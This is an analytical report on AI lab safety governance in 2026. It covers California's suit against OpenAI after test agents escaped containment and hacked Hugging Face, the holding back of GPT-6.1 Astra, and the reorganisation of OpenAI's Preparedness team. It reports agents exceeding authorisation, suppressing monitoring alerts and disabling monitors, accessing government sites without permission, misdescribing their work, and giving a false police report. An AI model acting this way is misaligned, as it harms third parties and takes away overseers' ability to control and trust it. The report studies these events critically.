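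Whether these decisions broke a rule depends on what OpenAI's policies required. Continuing was a breach if a policy required staff to stop any evaluation whose agents reached the internet, but a poor use of discretion if the policy let them judge how serious the activity was. The complaint's introduction mentions OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments but doesn't identify the policies the company allegedly broke.

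The state also objects that OpenAI deliberately tests its models without safeguards that it builds into the released versions. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for tests on a version that rarely refuses, so this practice is consistent with OpenAI's rules. But such a version needs a more secure test environment and closer supervision, and the state's argument that OpenAI provided neither is stronger.

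Most of these points remain in dispute:

| California's allegation | OpenAI's public response | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Every major laboratory has identified the same challenge, and OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards | Expert evidence on which precautions were reasonable in July |
| It broke its internal policies | Its statements to the press don't address this | The policies, and records of who let the tests continue |
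| It misled the public about its controls | It has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack | A comparison of its earlier assurances with the controls in place |
| It obstructed the state's investigation | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general | A list of what the state requested and what it received |

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, gave most of these responses in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He complained that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI. Other laboratories' difficulties don't settle whether OpenAI followed its own policies, though the complaint may be fair as an objection to Bonta's choice of which company to sue. OpenAI had also called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles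 Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without* (2026), but improvements made after the attack are weak evidence of what the rules required before it.

California's own evidence about OpenAI's internal decisions may also be limited. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but may not know them first-hand. The attorney general's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Such communications are unlikely to show who decided to continue a test. The state may have based its claim about internal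 policies on published reports of the attack or on what employees told it.

If the case goes far enough, the state could obtain internal records that might show whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the warnings before the attack. The committee belongs to the Foundation, one of the two defendants, so the suit could also test how well the nonprofit supervised the company.

Bonta could win without proving that OpenAI broke a policy. His first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Proof of a broken policy would help him show that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. His second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. A court could accept that argument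 even if every employee had followed every policy. So a company whose rules give executives discretion could still be liable for how they use it.

The state wants a court order that changes OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but an order would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties would. In principle, a judge could require someone outside the research team to approve the riskiest tests.

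No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK described the case as still at the allegations stage.

### Rules that depend on a working monitor

Bonta's complaint also raises doubts about OpenAI's rule, in force since August 2026, that certain training runs can't go ahead without monitoring. The Associated Press reports that he cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

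A training run that met the monitoring requirement on its first day could stop meeting it on its tenth if an agent switched off the monitor. Nobody would have decided to break the rule, and the log might simply contain no alerts. Staff can guard against this by occasionally sending the monitor a harmless fake incident and checking that an alert arrives.

Other developers could have the same problem. Johnson (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. An AI monitor can read far more than a person, but it may share blind spots with the model it monitors, as AI judges share errors with each other. If a rule requires only "monitoring", a company can comply with it by using a bad monitor.

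### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Companies can also weaken a review by reorganising the people who do it. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risks had passed to senior staff in existing teams, nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI called the change streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

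An OpenAI spokesperson denied the main claim, telling Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

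Despite the denial, both accounts describe senior staff leading separate areas of risk, and The Next Web says this arrangement isn't in dispute. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI kept the team's name while its members worked mostly for other managers. The denial doesn't mention how many people the team has, who leads it day to day or whether it has its own budget, which would be better evidence of a working team than its name.

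The published rules probably allowed the reorganisation. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework gave the Preparedness team specific jobs, but the 2025 version doesn't specify who writes the reports, so OpenAI can assign them to anyone. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions the head of Preparedness only as someone who may propose updates, so leaving the job vacant wouldn't obviously violate it.

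In the original article, Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain has it, and so does the Safety Advisory Group when it reviews a model. Specialists who work beside the engineers may also find problems sooner than a separate team would. It is also reassuring that these specialists report to Jain, because they would have more reason to keep quiet about problems if they reported to the managers of the research they assess.

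Dividing the work by subject can leave dangers with nobody responsible for them. The three areas that OpenAI listed match the three that its framework tracks. The attack on Hugging Face involved cyber skills, but it also involved agents escaping a test environment and a warning that nobody acted on. A cyber specialist might reasonably think that containment was someone else's job. The earlier interviews with ethics staff also suggest that reviewers lose the contacts through which they hear about products when teams are reorganised, even if everybody keeps a job.

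The timing doesn't show why OpenAI made the change. Executives could have been trying to fix weaknesses the attack had exposed, carrying out an earlier plan, or reducing the influence of people who had raised uncomfortable questions. Neither account includes evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News, Jain said the model didn't stay reliably enough within what users had authorised and didn't describe its work to them well enough.

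Jain described a trade-off in training models to persist. A model that stops at the first obstacle is "lazy" and frustrates its users, but one trained to keep going may treat a missing permission as just another obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the change that made it more useful may also have made it more likely to exceed its instructions.

A hypothetical example shows why a product owner and a safety team could disagree about such a model. Suppose the old model completes 70 of every 100 tasks and exceeds its authority in one, while the new model completes 85 and exceeds its authority in four. The new model then completes five more tasks for each additional violation. Many customers would accept that tradeoff if a typical violation meant editing the wrong spreadsheet. Hardly anyone would if one violation in a thousand resembled the attack on Hugging Face, but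 the tests might include too few tasks to reveal a violation that rare.

It is unclear who made the decision. Under the 2025 framework, it would have belonged to Altman or someone he designated, and the board's Safety and Security Committee could have halted the release. Jain gave the reasons in public but didn't claim to have made the decision, and Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's statement didn't include test results or specify how far below the bar the model fell.

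It is also unclear which rule, if any, OpenAI was applying. Its May 2025 promise to block launches over deception or unreliability seems to cover a model that misdescribes its own work, though neither news report connects the two. If staff had set the threshold before testing the model, OpenAI kept to a rule despite commercial pressure. It is less reassuring if they decided what was acceptable after seeing the results, because executives then chose caution at their own discretion and could be more lenient with the next model.

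The reports also differ on what OpenAI decided. CBS News wrote that the company had chosen not to release the model, while Beaumont called it a delay. Both descriptions may be right if OpenAI retrains the model and launches it later.

OpenAI had reasons both to launch and to wait. It announced the decision on a Monday, the day before Altman gave the keynote at its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. But AI executives were due to meet President Trump on the day of the keynote, and the company had just disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, so a launch that week could have been embarrassing. OpenAI had also released earlier Astra models, so it lost less by waiting than a company with nothing else to sell would have.

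The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a finished model over behaviour that is less than catastrophic. It is weaker evidence that safety staff can win a disagreement with an executive, because nobody has reported that an executive wanted to launch.

### Pauses in training and limits on use

The week before the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont reports that it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. CBS News describes the information they read on the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites as publicly available, so the unauthorised access seems to have done little harm in those cases.

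Stopping training over such cases is stricter than the 2025 framework's definition of severe harm would require. But OpenAI didn't say who had to be confident or what evidence would be enough, so the people who ordered the pause could end it whenever they felt ready without breaking their promise.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training new frontier models is harder to interpret. The company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, so outsiders can't identify an objection it accepted or a rule it followed. CBS News reports that Anthropic also announced in September that it had blocked scientists from using Claude, its main model, in ways that could support biological weapons development. This decision affected users of a model the company had already released. Anthropic probably lost a few customers as a result, whereas holding back a model affects all of them.

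In January 2026, Meta imposed a broader restriction by suspending teenagers' access to its AI characters. It may have been following its child safety staff's advice, but if so, it took two years to act on it.

Google's published reports are less useful here, because a company has little reason to write a technical report about a model it abandoned. If Google's Launch Review forum has refused any models, the public may never have heard of them.

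### Which decisions become public

Outsiders see a small and unrepresentative share of these decisions. Employees have more reason to talk to a journalist when an executive rejects their warning than when it leads to a quiet fix, and companies prefer to announce the cases in which they were careful. Leaks and announcements therefore don't show how often safety staff get their way.

Suppose two companies each receive 100 safety objections in a year, accept 60 and override 40. At the first company, employees leak eight of the overrides and management publicises three of the accepted objections, so 73% of the cases the public sees are overrides. At the second, employees leak one override and management publicises 15 accepted objections, so only 6% of the visible cases are overrides. The first company looks much more reckless than the second, although both overrode the same number of objections.

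Lawsuits can uncover documents that neither side would have volunteered. Much of the sworn testimony about the events at OpenAI in November 2023 exists only because Elon Musk sued. But lawyers choose which documents to file, as Meta complained in the New Mexico case, and they sue over harms that a court can remedy. A company that launches a model against its safety team's advice will rarely be sued if no visible harm follows, even if it avoided harm only by luck.

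Lawsuits also concentrate on certain companies and products. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot caused to users. Because ChatGPT has so many users, OpenAI is more likely to face such cases than a smaller company with the same safety practices.

Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also alleges that one of Anthropic's models gave a false report to the Philadelphia police and that Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These incidents support Pusateri's point that the problem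 extends beyond OpenAI. They don't show which company's problem is worst, because the groups could include only incidents that somebody had noticed and reported.

The same caution applies to the 80 incidents that Bonta cites against OpenAI. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported them itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that searched its logs less thoroughly would have found fewer. If courts and journalists treat a high count as proof of carelessness, other developers will have a reason not to search their own logs. Bonta could answer that OpenAI still hasn't disclosed every incident it knows about, and that a company shouldn't gain protection by reporting only some of them. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking every large developer to search the same kinds of logs over the same period and report both what it found and how much it searched.
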